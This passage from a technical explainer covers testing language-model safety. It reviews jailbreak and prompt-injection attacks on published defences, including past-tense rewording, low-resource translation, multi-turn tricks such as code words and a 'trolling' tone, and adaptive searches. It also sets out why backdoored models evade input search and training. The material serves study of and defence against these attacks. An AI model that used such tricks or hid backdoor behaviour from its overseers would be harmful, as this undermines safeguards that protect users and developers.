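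3. **Pick a rare continuation.** If the text before "Barack" is "The first name [", GPT-2 is likely to close the bracket instead of writing "Obama". The researchers chose the least likely continuation they had seen, which appeared about once in a million strings.
4. **Run the attack.** The attack had to find any string that produced this continuation. It didn't have to be the string that the researchers had found.

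The strings had 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens. Because so few attacks succeeded, Carlini and colleagues also let them use more tokens than the known solution needed. These are the averages over eight sets of problems:

| Tokens allowed, compared with the known solution | Solved by ARCA | Solved by GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| The same number | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
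| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

ARCA, the better attack, missed almost nine out of ten solutions at first and more than two-thirds even with ten times as many tokens. If one string in a million works, a million more random guesses would have about a 63% chance of finding one. Random guessing would therefore have beaten both attacks, although a million guesses may take more computation than either attack used.

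The target words in this test were harmless, and GPT-2 had no safety training. Carlini and colleagues expected the attacks to do no better on safety-trained models, because GPT-2 is easier to attack. The low success rates on Vicuna were therefore poor evidence that the model was robust.

Carlini and colleagues had another reason to doubt that a model is safe when a search over text finds nothing. Some chatbots also accept pictures, which the software converts into vectors of the same kind as token embeddings. The researchers used gradients to adjust the pixels of a picture and got three such systems to produce toxic text in every attempt. This showed that some vectors made these models produce harmful output, but not whether any real text had the same effect. The researchers conjectured that a better search over text would succeed against models with safety training, but said they could not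 prove it.

GCG confirmed the conjecture about a month later. Zou and colleagues tried to make Vicuna produce 100 harmful sentences word for word. GCG succeeded for 88 of them, AutoPrompt for 25 and GBDA for none. When any harmful answer to a request counted, GCG succeeded for 99 of 100 requests. A developer who tested Vicuna only with GBDA would have measured a success rate near zero, even though GCG could break the model almost every time.

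### Re-testing published defences

The same thing happened on a larger scale in 2025, when Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 published defences. Most had originally shown attack success rates near zero. The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of old attacks or general-purpose searches, whereas Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence. For example, when they trained an attacker model, they gave it the method description from the defence's paper.

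Three of the 12 defences train the model on adversarial examples. Circuit breakers are meant to stop jailbreaks, while StruQ and MetaSecAlign are meant to stop prompt injections. Against circuit breakers and StruQ, Nasr and colleagues used an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, with 32 sessions of five attempts for each case. Against MetaSecAlign, they used an evolutionary search with up to 800 queries. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a series on his blog, gives the figures from their chart:

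| Defence | Success rate of the earlier or weaker attack | Success rate of the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8% | 100% |
| StruQ | 62% | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% |

The other nine defences use special prompts, filters or hidden checks. Attack success rates against them rose from 0–28% to 71–99%. Nasr and colleagues checked all the successful attacks by hand, so mistakes by an automated judge don't explain the increase. The rates aren't comparable between defences, because the tests differed.

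MetaSecAlign is Llama 3.3 70B with additional training, so the two models can be compared directly. The training cut a fixed attack's success rate from 35% to 5%, but it cut the search's success rate only from 100% to 96%. Successful searches typically needed 14 queries on the original model and 37 on the trained version. The training therefore made attacks harder, but an automated attacker can easily make 37 queries.

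A model can still be vulnerable even if one attack never succeeds against it. On GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, the fixed attack never succeeded, but the search succeeded 75% of the time. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise this rate.

How much the attacker knows also matters. MELON, one of the nine other defences, runs an AI agent a second time without the user's request to see whether it still takes the same actions. If it does, hidden instructions are probably responsible. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search got past MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know MELON was there, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

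A search can also stop too soon. Against Data Sentinel, a detector for prompt injections, the reinforcement-learning attacker at first received uniformly low scores. Partway through training, it found a few prompts that partly worked and quickly refined them into a reliable attack. A tester who had stopped before then would have seen little sign that the attack would succeed, and would have reported that the defence held.

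The human competition provides another test with known answers, because the participants together broke every scenario, including those the search missed. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios, and the best of them succeeded in 75%. The search succeeded in 69%, and the other two people did worse than the search. A tester relying on any one of these attackers would have wrongly judged at least a quarter of the scenarios safe.

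Other adversarially trained models may be harder to break than the ones in these three results. Nasr and colleagues attribute the failures to training on attacks that were weak or prepared in advance. They note that in work on images, adversarial training has produced meaningful robustness only when the search runs inside the training loop, and only against the kinds of attack the search uses. They also write that the most a test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence of safety if the testers tried hard to break the model.

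### What a run of clean answers can show

Random sampling avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on a clever search. Testers draw prompts at random from ordinary use and count the failures in the model's answers. If they find none, they can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate.

Suppose that each answer is a failure with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ answers without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit with 95% confidence is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

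$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting new operations with no deaths or complications. If a surgeon has done 100 operations without a death, the risk of death could still be as high as 3%.

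If a language model gives 100,000 answers without a failure, testers can set an upper limit of 3 in 100,000 on its failure rate. If the true rate were higher, they would see no failures in that many answers less than 5% of the time. But a rate of 3 in 100,000 would still produce 30,000 failures in a billion answers. To lower the limit to one in a billion, testers would need about 3 billion answers without a failure. The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero.

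The calculation also assumes that the testers would notice a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a study reports no harmful events. For language models, the detection method is the judge. If the judge missed 47% of failures, as PAIR's did, the limit would rise from 3 to about 5.7 in 100,000, or 57,000 failures in a billion uses.

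The rule also assumes that the answers come from the same kind of prompts that people will send after release, so it doesn't cover attackers, who choose their prompts deliberately. For example, Ziegler and colleagues' injury classifier almost never failed on ordinary stories but failed badly under attack.

For the same reason, testers can't apply the rule to a failed attack. If GCG tries 256,000 suffixes without success, they can't conclude that the failure rate in ordinary use is below 3 in 256,000, because the suffixes aren't a random sample of what users write. They aren't a random sample of all suffixes either, since each one depends on those before it.

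A successful attack doesn't show how often the failure occurs either, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. A search may find a prompt that no user would send, or one that causes a failure only once in a thousand attempts.

### The same question 10,000 times

A model draws its answers at random, so a prompt that usually gets a safe answer can occasionally get a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five open models 313 plainly harmful requests without any jailbreak. They first generated one answer to each request by always choosing the most likely token. They then drew 10,000 random answers per request and counted the requests that received at least one harmful answer.

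| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last four models look about equally safe with one answer per request, but with 10,000 answers per request, Llama 3.1 8B gives harmful answers to about four times as many requests as Olmo. An automated judge scored the answers, and its mistakes accumulate over 10,000 attempts, so the true figures may be lower. But if those mistakes caused most of the increase, the models' figures would probably be more similar.

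Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of rare events. They made an unsafe copy of the model by shifting its hidden activations away from refusal, drew answers from the copy, and corrected for the fact that the copy gives harmful answers more often. The estimate is

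$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

where $y_1, \dots, y_k$ are the copy's answers, $p(y_i)$ and $q(y_i)$ are the probabilities of each answer in the original and the copy, and $h(y_i)$ is 1 if the judge considers the answer harmful and 0 if not.

Suppose the detective-novel chatbot answers a question with "It was the gardener" once in 10,000 times, and the unsafe copy does so half the time. Testers who drew 500 answers from the original would have a 95% chance of seeing no spoiler. In 500 answers from the copy, they would see about 250. They would weight each spoiler by the ratio of the two probabilities, 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, which is the original's correct rate.

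Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers with this method than with ordinary sampling. But the method is only reliable if the copy fails in the same ways as the original. If the chatbot also names the gardener in Welsh once in 10,000 answers and the copy almost never does, the estimate will usually be half the true rate. Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage.

Yang and colleagues extended importance sampling to much rarer events by training the weights of a copy of the model to make a chosen event more likely, while limiting how far the copy could differ from the original. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For one family of events, with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting the compute used for training.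 On GPT-2, for events rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of the estimates were typically within a factor of 16 of the true value.

A factor of 16 is accurate enough to distinguish a failure that will happen every day from one that will probably never happen. However, the largest model tested had only about 2.6 billion weights, and the researchers used events whose probability they could verify, such as whether particular tokens appear in the output. Researchers must also specify the prompt and the failure, so the method can measure a known risk but can't search for prompts with unknown risks.

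Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording of a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An accurate estimate of this probability for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when millions of people ask in their own words.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to estimate how risky the worst prompt will be among far more prompts than the developer can test. The method is useful mainly when the test itself contains no failures. It starts by measuring each test prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that the prompt gets a particular bad output. A prompt with a probability of one in 10,000 will almost certainly pass an ordinary test, but it is closer to failing than one with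 a probability of one in a billion.

The method then looks at how the risk of the worst prompts grows with the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

The score rises as $p$ rises. Let $Q(n)$ be the score that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, many kinds of data follow a straight line at the extreme end:

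$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b$$

Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to larger values of $n$.

If each original probability is written as a power of ten, the exponent shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. In the invented example below, a test of 1,000 prompts shows the exponent shrinking from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. The forecast multiplies it by two-thirds again for each further tenfold increase.

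| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{-6}$, or 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | $10^{-4}$, or 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{-1.19}$, or 6.5% | Forecast |

If testers had sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts, they would almost certainly have seen no failures. But according to the forecast, a million prompts would probably include one that fails about once in 15 attempts.

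The developer can also use the forecast to estimate the chance of at least one failure when each of $n$ prompts gets one answer:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the elicitation probability of prompt $i$. This chance can be high even when no single prompt is very risky. If 100,000 prompts each have a probability of one in 50,000, it is about 86%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers tested 100 to 1,000 of these prompts and used the results to forecast the risk of the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 of them. They did this for two Claude models from 2024, both before and after safety training. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence instead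 of judging complete answers.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The other 28% must therefore have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so the method is sometimes badly wrong. The share within a factor of ten rose to 86% when a test of 900 prompts was used to forecast the risk for 90,000. The method was still better than fitting a bell curve to all the scores, which had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The bell curve also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Developers should worry most about underestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

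In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of dangerous information. They used only substances for which none of the 100 test prompts got this information more than half the time. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether a larger set would contain such a prompt. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, although such answers may be a poor guide to what a model does in practice.

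The forecasts can also help developers decide how to continue a search. Jones and colleagues compared two models that write test prompts, one cheap and the other more capable but at least ten times as expensive. They used the forecasts to predict which model would find the riskiest prompt on a fixed budget. The predictions were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that did better more often. When the two models' results differed by a factor of more than 100, the predictions were right 79% of the time.

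Even the longest of these forecasts covered less than 1,000 times as many prompts as the test. Forecasting from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones extends the line by a factor of a million, and nobody has checked whether it stays straight that far. The forecast also depends on only ten prompts, so a different random test can give a noticeably different result.

The most important assumption is that the test prompts and the real prompts come from the same source. Jones and colleagues suggest making the test realistic by using records of past use or a small trial release. This should work reasonably well for users who behave much as they did before, but it works less well for attackers, who change their prompts when the old ones fail, and for users who find new things to do with a more capable model.

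The forecast also relies on risk increasing smoothly from one prompt to the next, so that near misses in the test are a sign of worse prompts to come. A backdoor may produce no near misses, so if none of the test prompts contains the trigger, a model with a backdoor could have the same ten highest scores, and therefore the same forecast, as a model without one.

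## Why does robustness to known attacks not carry over to new ones?

R2D2 trains a model against the GCG attack. It reduced GCG's success rate to 5.5%, but a different attack, PAIR, still succeeded 48% of the time. Hu and colleagues attribute failures like this to two errors that add together. Training can miss the worst input near a training prompt (search error), and the training prompts can represent too little of natural language (coverage error). Most work on adversarial training has focused on searching better near the training prompts, which does little to reduce the coverage error.

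### Search error and coverage error

Suppose a developer could list every prompt that people might write, along with how common each one is. For each prompt, the developer would find the small change to its token embeddings that does the most damage, and record the model's loss there. (A high loss means that a harmful answer is likely.) The average of these worst losses, weighted by how common the prompts are, is the population robust risk:

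$$R_{\text{pop}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $q$ is the distribution of natural text, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer and $\Delta$ is the set of allowed changes $\delta$. Hu and colleagues restrict $q$ to harmful answers, so a prompt's weight is proportional to how often it comes before harmful text.

Nobody has such a list. Developers instead average over the $n$ prompts in their training set, which gives the empirical robust risk:

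$$R_{\text{emp}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x_i+\delta, y_i)$$

They can't be sure of finding each maximum either. If $\hat{R}$ is the average loss that their search does find, the risk they fail to see is

$$R_{\text{pop}} - \hat{R} = \underbrace{(R_{\text{pop}} - R_{\text{emp}})}_{\text{coverage error}} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{emp}} - \hat{R})}_{\text{search error}}$$

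Suppose the developers of the detective-novel chatbot train it on direct questions about the murderer, using the chance of a spoiler as the loss. In this example, with invented numbers, the changes their search finds to those questions produce a spoiler 2% of the time, while the worst possible changes would produce one 5% of the time. Across everything readers might ask, including quiz questions and requests for plot summaries, the worst changes would produce a spoiler 30% of the time. The search therefore misses 28 percentage points of the worst-case rate. A perfect search over the training questions would reveal only 3 of those points, because the other 25 come from questions outside the training set.

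Even a low population robust risk would not protect a model from a determined attacker. This measure takes the worst case only over small changes to each prompt and then averages over prompts, so a rare wording that always works hardly raises it, even though an attacker can send that wording every time.

### The past tense

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (July 2024) tested a very simple rewording. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn 100 harmful requests for instructions into questions about how people did these things in the past. They tried 20 rewordings of each request and counted a success if GPT-4 judged at least one of the answers harmful. They then repeated the test with the future tense.

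| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

The 20 attempts explain only part of the increase, since a single past-tense rewording worked for 57% of the requests on GPT-4o. R2D2, the only model in the table known for its adversarial training, did worst. But some of the answers were probably too general to help anyone. With a judge that required specific details, the past-tense success rate was 65% for GPT-4o and 56% for R2D2.

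By that stricter judge, the already known attack of adding GCG suffixes made for another model worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o. Rewording requests in the past tense, which researchers had not yet published as an attack, also worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its success rate rose to 65% on GPT-4o.

The gap was easy to close once somebody had found it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 requests, mixed with ordinary conversations, and tested it on 50 other requests. When refusals made up 5% of the training data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to zero, but the model refused 22% of borderline harmless requests, up from 3%. When refusals made up 2% of the data, the attack succeeded 24% of the time and the model refused 6% of the borderline requests.

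Those results concern text models from 2024, but the weakness has since turned up in image generators. *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) reports success rates of 83% on Google's Nano Banana Pro, 67% on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 100% on SDXL, an older open model with weaker filters. This attack adds stronger historical cues after each refusal and asks for more harmful images after each success, so these rates don't reflect the past tense alone. Average success rates were lower in another comparison in the paper, at 34% for a single rewording and 62% for the adaptive version.

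### Other languages

In October 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach, in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated 520 harmful instructions with Google Translate, sent them to GPT-4, and translated the answers back for people to label. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of the instructions in English, but 53% in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic. These are low-resource languages, meaning little text in them is available for training.

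An attacker who tried four low-resource languages for each instruction would have succeeded against GPT-4 79% of the time. The success rate was 22% with four languages that have a moderate amount of text, such as Thai and Ukrainian, and 11% with four that have a lot, such as Chinese and Italian. The attack also works only if the model understands the language reasonably well. In Hmong, two-thirds of the answers were unclear, often because GPT-4 just identified the language or translated the request into English.

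Translating a harmful request into another language, by itself, now seems to achieve little against the leading models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) reports a repeat of an older translation test on 13 models from 2025 and 2026, in ten languages. The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave harmful answers in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese at rates within about one percentage point of those in high-resource languages.

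Other work from 2026 is less encouraging. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested 18 languages and found that requests a model reliably refuses in English can still get harmful answers in other languages. Mixing languages within one prompt still worked, even with the lowest-resource languages tested. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a research review, also concludes that models are less safe in languages with less text, but part of its evidence is as old as the GPT-4 experiment. The *ROK-FORTRESS* result is the better guide to plain translation on the biggest companies' models, but it doesn't settle the question for smaller developers' models or for mixed-language prompts.

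### Conversations over several turns

Most automated attacks put everything into one message, whereas a person can build up to a harmful request over several messages. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (August 2024), Li, Han and colleagues hired experienced red teamers to attack defended versions of Llama 3 8B through a chat window. Each person had up to 30 minutes per request, and up to three people could try the same one. The table compares their results with those of six automated single-message attacks, including GCG and PAIR, on 240 harmful requests. In the last column, a request counts as broken if any of the six automated attacks worked.

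| Defence | People, over several turns | Any of six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| Latent adversarial training | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DeRTa, which also trains refusals later in an answer | 87.9% | 68.3% |

More than 91% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn. Some red teamers asked a series of questions that each looked harmless. Circuit breakers tended to produce gibberish after certain words, so one red teamer described viruses without using the word, told the model to call them "bands", and then asked about bands. A game of Opposite Day, a favourite trick against another defence, rarely worked on the model with latent adversarial training, but one red teamer found that asking for a "trolling" tone worked perfectly.

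The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra turns, because the people were also more inventive than the programs, could change how random the model's answers were, and cost far more. Li and colleagues warn against treating it as like-for-like. But it does show that a 10% success rate for six automated attacks was a very poor predictor of what a skilled person could do in half an hour.

Evidence on long conversations with current models is limited. In *ADVERSA* (2026), an attacker model held five conversations with each of three models. It succeeded twice against Claude Opus 4.6 and once each against Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Three successes came in the first round and one in the second, so later rounds added none. Fifteen conversations are also too few to estimate a success rate.

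*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports a much larger automated test that shows which kinds of attack still work. The test used 7,826 harmful requests against three Anthropic models and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, such as ciphers and stock role-play | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
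| One persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| TAP, which revises its prompts after seeing the replies | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

The old fixed disguises hardly work any more, but an attacker that responds to refusals still succeeds on 5–9% of requests. Robustness also didn't improve steadily from one release to the next. Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, was the easiest to persuade, although Franco used a newer attacker model against it, which may account for some of the difference. Opus 4.8 complied more often with technical requests such as writing ransomware, and Fable 5.1 with requests involving psychological manipulation.

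### Distributional adversarial training

Hu and colleagues designed distributional adversarial training (DAT) to reduce both errors at once. Its inpainting prompts cover a wide range of natural language, and its embedding perturbations explore the surroundings of each prompt. The procedure has three steps:

1. **Choose answers.** The researchers took the openings of harmful answers to 100 requests from the training part of *HarmBench*.
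2. **Sample and filter prompts.** A diffusion model called LLaDA filled in 1,000 prompts for each answer, and the researchers kept the 16 that worked best on the model they wanted to protect, 1,600 in all.
3. **Perturb and update.** During training, the software changed each prompt's embeddings over 20 steps to make the harmful answer more likely, then updated the weights. It set no practical limit on the size of the change, so only the number of steps restrained the attack.

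The loss combines the steps:

$$L_{\text{DAT}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim D_{\text{harm}},\; x \sim p_{\text{diff}}(x \mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\big(\log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(\text{refusal} \mid x+\delta)\big)\Big] + \lambda L_{\text{KL}}$$

$D_{\text{harm}}$ is the set of harmful answers, and $p_{\text{diff}}(x \mid y)$ is the diffusion model's distribution over prompts $x$ for a given answer $y$. The outer average addresses the coverage error, and the maximum addresses the search error. The KL term keeps the model close to its original behaviour on harmless prompts.

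Hu and colleagues tested the result on 100 requests from a different collection. These are the attack success rates for Llama 3 8B:

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Plain request, 1,000 tries | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| Embedding-space training | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |
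| Inpainting prompts without perturbations | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |

Embedding-space training nearly eliminated successful GCG and best-of-N attacks but left the model open to inpainting, whose prompts read like ordinary text. Training only on inpainting prompts cut inpainting's success rate to 23% but left best-of-N's at 88%. With either method, at least one attack succeeded on 88% of requests. DAT, which combines the two, lowered that rate to 36%. On Qwen2.5-14B, the same rate was 93% after embedding-space training, 75% after MixAT and 18% after DAT.

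In the experiments on prompt selection, even one effective prompt per harmful answer gave more protection against inpainting than 16 ineffective ones, so the quantity of data alone does not explain the gain.

Hu and colleagues back the method with a theorem. Let $R_{\text{diff}}$ be the robust risk over the diffusion model's prompts instead of natural ones. If the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, then

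$$|R_{\text{pop}} - R_{\text{diff}}| \le 2M\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how far the diffusion model's prompts differ from natural prompts for the same answer, averaged over harmful answers. The measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of prompts. If a tenth of the natural prompts for an answer are in Welsh and the diffusion model never writes Welsh, the distance for that answer is at least 0.1. With $M = 1$ and an average distance of 0.1, the two risks could differ by up to 0.2.

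The theorem explains why a better diffusion model should help, but it gives no guarantee for the trained models. Hu and colleagues don't measure $\varepsilon$, and they train on 1,600 filtered prompts, not the diffusion model's full distribution.

The test results also warrant some caution. Inpainting is a new attack for a model trained with MixAT, but DAT uses it in training, so for DAT only the requests are new. Hu and colleagues also didn't test past-tense rewording or translation, although they cite both as the failures they want to fix.

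PAIR is a fairer test of how well DAT's robustness carries over to new attacks, because DAT's training didn't use it. Akhondzadeh and colleagues re-tested DAT with a stronger version of PAIR, which accounts for most of their higher totals. In that re-test, DAT cut PAIR's success rate from 70% to 38% on Llama and from 92% to 35% on Qwen. DAT's robustness therefore partly extends to PAIR, but the attack still works on more than a third of requests.

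### Narrow data, shortcuts and uneven generalisation

The simplest explanation for all these failures is that the training data is too narrow. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think models fail to refuse past-tense requests because the refusal examples used in training rarely look like them. Their fine-tuning experiment supports this, since training on 394 examples about 50 requests protected the model on 50 others. DAT's results also support the narrow-data explanation.

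But missing data can't fully explain these failures, because refusals sometimes carry over to inputs that safety training didn't cover. Companies have done most of their safety training in English, yet GPT-4 refused 99% of the harmful instructions in Italian. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that a model represents the same idea similarly in different languages, so a refusal learned in English carries over, while different tenses need different representations. This is a conjecture, and GPT-4 refused less reliably in Zulu, so the carryover between languages was limited.

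Yong and colleagues favour an explanation known as mismatched generalisation. A model learns its abilities from a very large body of text and its refusals from a much smaller set of examples, so it can understand some requests that its safety training didn't cover. Ifebi and colleagues found signs of this in the hidden activations for requests in low-resource languages. The mechanism that produces refusals was intact, but the harmful requests didn't activate it strongly enough.

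If this were the main cause, we might expect more capable models to have wider gaps, since they understand more kinds of input. But the gap for translated requests shrank as models improved. The models' better knowledge of Swahili may have helped refusals carry over, or the companies may have added translated requests to their safety training.

A third possibility is shortcut learning, in which the model learns a feature that happens to separate harmful from harmless requests in the training data, such as an alarming word or a present-tense command. The "bands" trick fits this explanation well. So does the finding that past-tense rewording worked less often for harassment and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that specific words make harmful requests in those categories easier to recognize. Shortcuts should also cause mistakes on harmless prompts. Akhondzadeh and colleagues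 found that Qwen with DAT refused 14 of 25 harmless prompts about historical events, while the original model refused none. They caution that such errors don't reveal what the model has learned.

Both explanations can be true, since narrow data allows a shortcut to succeed in training, but they have different implications for developers. If narrow data is the only problem, adding more kinds of prompt should steadily reduce the failures. If the model relies on shortcuts, new data helps only if the shortcut fails on it, and otherwise the model may learn another one, such as refusing anything about the past.

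The evidence so far favours adding broader data, though this increases over-refusal. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues attacked Qwen with DAT to collect new training prompts, 130 of the 144 successes came from PAIR. After two rounds of adversarial self-distillation on such prompts, the share of test requests for which at least one attack succeeded fell from 44% to 1%, and the share of safe prompts answered fell from 50% to 35%. But the test used the same kinds of attack as the training, and none translated a request or built it up over several turns.

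## Why are backdoors especially hard to find by searching inputs?

A backdoor with a secret trigger can defeat both steps of adversarial training. The inner search may get no signal that it is close to the trigger, and until it finds the trigger, the outer update has no harmful answer to correct.

### A search with no partial credit

Suppose someone has planted a backdoor in the detective-novel chatbot. The chatbot names the murderer if the question ends with one particular string of five randomly chosen tokens, and refuses otherwise. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the number of possible strings is

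$$32{,}000^5 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{22}$$

A developer who tried a million strings a second would need about a billion years to try them all.

A search can succeed even when the number of possibilities is huge. GCG's 20-token suffixes come from a far larger set than the possible triggers, but GCG often succeeds because many suffixes work and each better token raises the score a little. If each correct token of the trigger also raised the score, the developer could find the five tokens one at a time, in at most 5 × 32,000 = 160,000 tests. At the same speed, that would take about a sixth of a second.

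If a backdoor has an exact five-token trigger, a string with four correct tokens gets the same refusal as a string with none, so a search can't find the trigger one token at a time. Gradients don't help either, because the backdoor has no effect on the answer until all five tokens are in place.

Whether a real backdoor gives partial credit depends on how the network recognises its trigger. Imagine a gate inside the chatbot with a value $g$ between 0 (closed) and 1 (open), which sets the probability of a spoiler. An exact gate opens only for the complete trigger. A graded gate adds up the evidence, for example like this:

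$$g = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = 8m - 20$$

Here $m$ is the number of trigger tokens in the right place.

| Correct tokens | Chance of a spoiler with an exact gate | Chance of a spoiler with a graded gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 in a billion |
| 1 | 0 | 6 in a million |
| 2 | 0 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0 | 98.2% |
| 4 | 0 | over 99.99% |
| 5 | 100% | over 99.99% |

About 10 billion strings have at least three correct tokens, and any of them opens the graded gate. Random guessing at a million strings a second would find one in about 38 days on average. A developer who can read the model's probabilities can search much faster by building up the trigger token by token, because the first correct token raises the probability of a spoiler from 2 in a billion to 6 in a million. A developer who sees only the text of the answers would need about 160,000 answers, on average, to get one spoiler from a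 string with one correct token.

### A training signal of zero

The gate also explains why training can leave a backdoor alone. Suppose the chatbot mixes two policies, where a policy is a rule that gives each possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability:

$$p(y \mid x) = \big(1-g(x)\big)\,p_{\text{safe}}(y \mid x) + g(x)\,p_{\text{harm}}(y \mid x)$$

If no training prompt contains the trigger, an exact gate stays closed throughout training. The harmful policy then has no effect on any answer. For a training loss $L = -\log p(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the desired refusal, the gradient for a weight $\varphi$ that only the harmful policy uses is

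$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \varphi} = -\frac{g(x)}{p(y \mid x)}\,\frac{\partial p_{\text{harm}}(y \mid x)}{\partial \varphi} = 0$$

Training can reduce the loss to zero without changing the harmful policy. Adversarial training adds harder prompts, but they don't change that policy either unless one of them contains the trigger. The search may find a jailbreak that works on the safe policy, and the update may fix it, which lowers the attack success rate but leaves the backdoor in place.

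A graded gate never closes completely, so prompts without the trigger still provide a training signal, but it is tiny. Suppose the safe policy always refuses and the harmful one always names the murderer. The toward loss is then $-\log(1-g)$, and its slope with respect to $z$ is $g$. A prompt without any trigger tokens therefore pushes the gate towards closing with a strength of about 2 in a billion. A prompt with the full trigger pushes with a strength of almost 1, so one such example would do about as much to close the gate as 500 million examples without any trigger tokens.

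In real networks, unlike in the toy model, a backdoor shares weights with the rest of the network's behaviour, so training on other prompts can weaken or even strengthen the backdoor. The toy model proves only that a network can behave well on every training prompt while its backdoor remains untouched.

### Five backdoored chatbots

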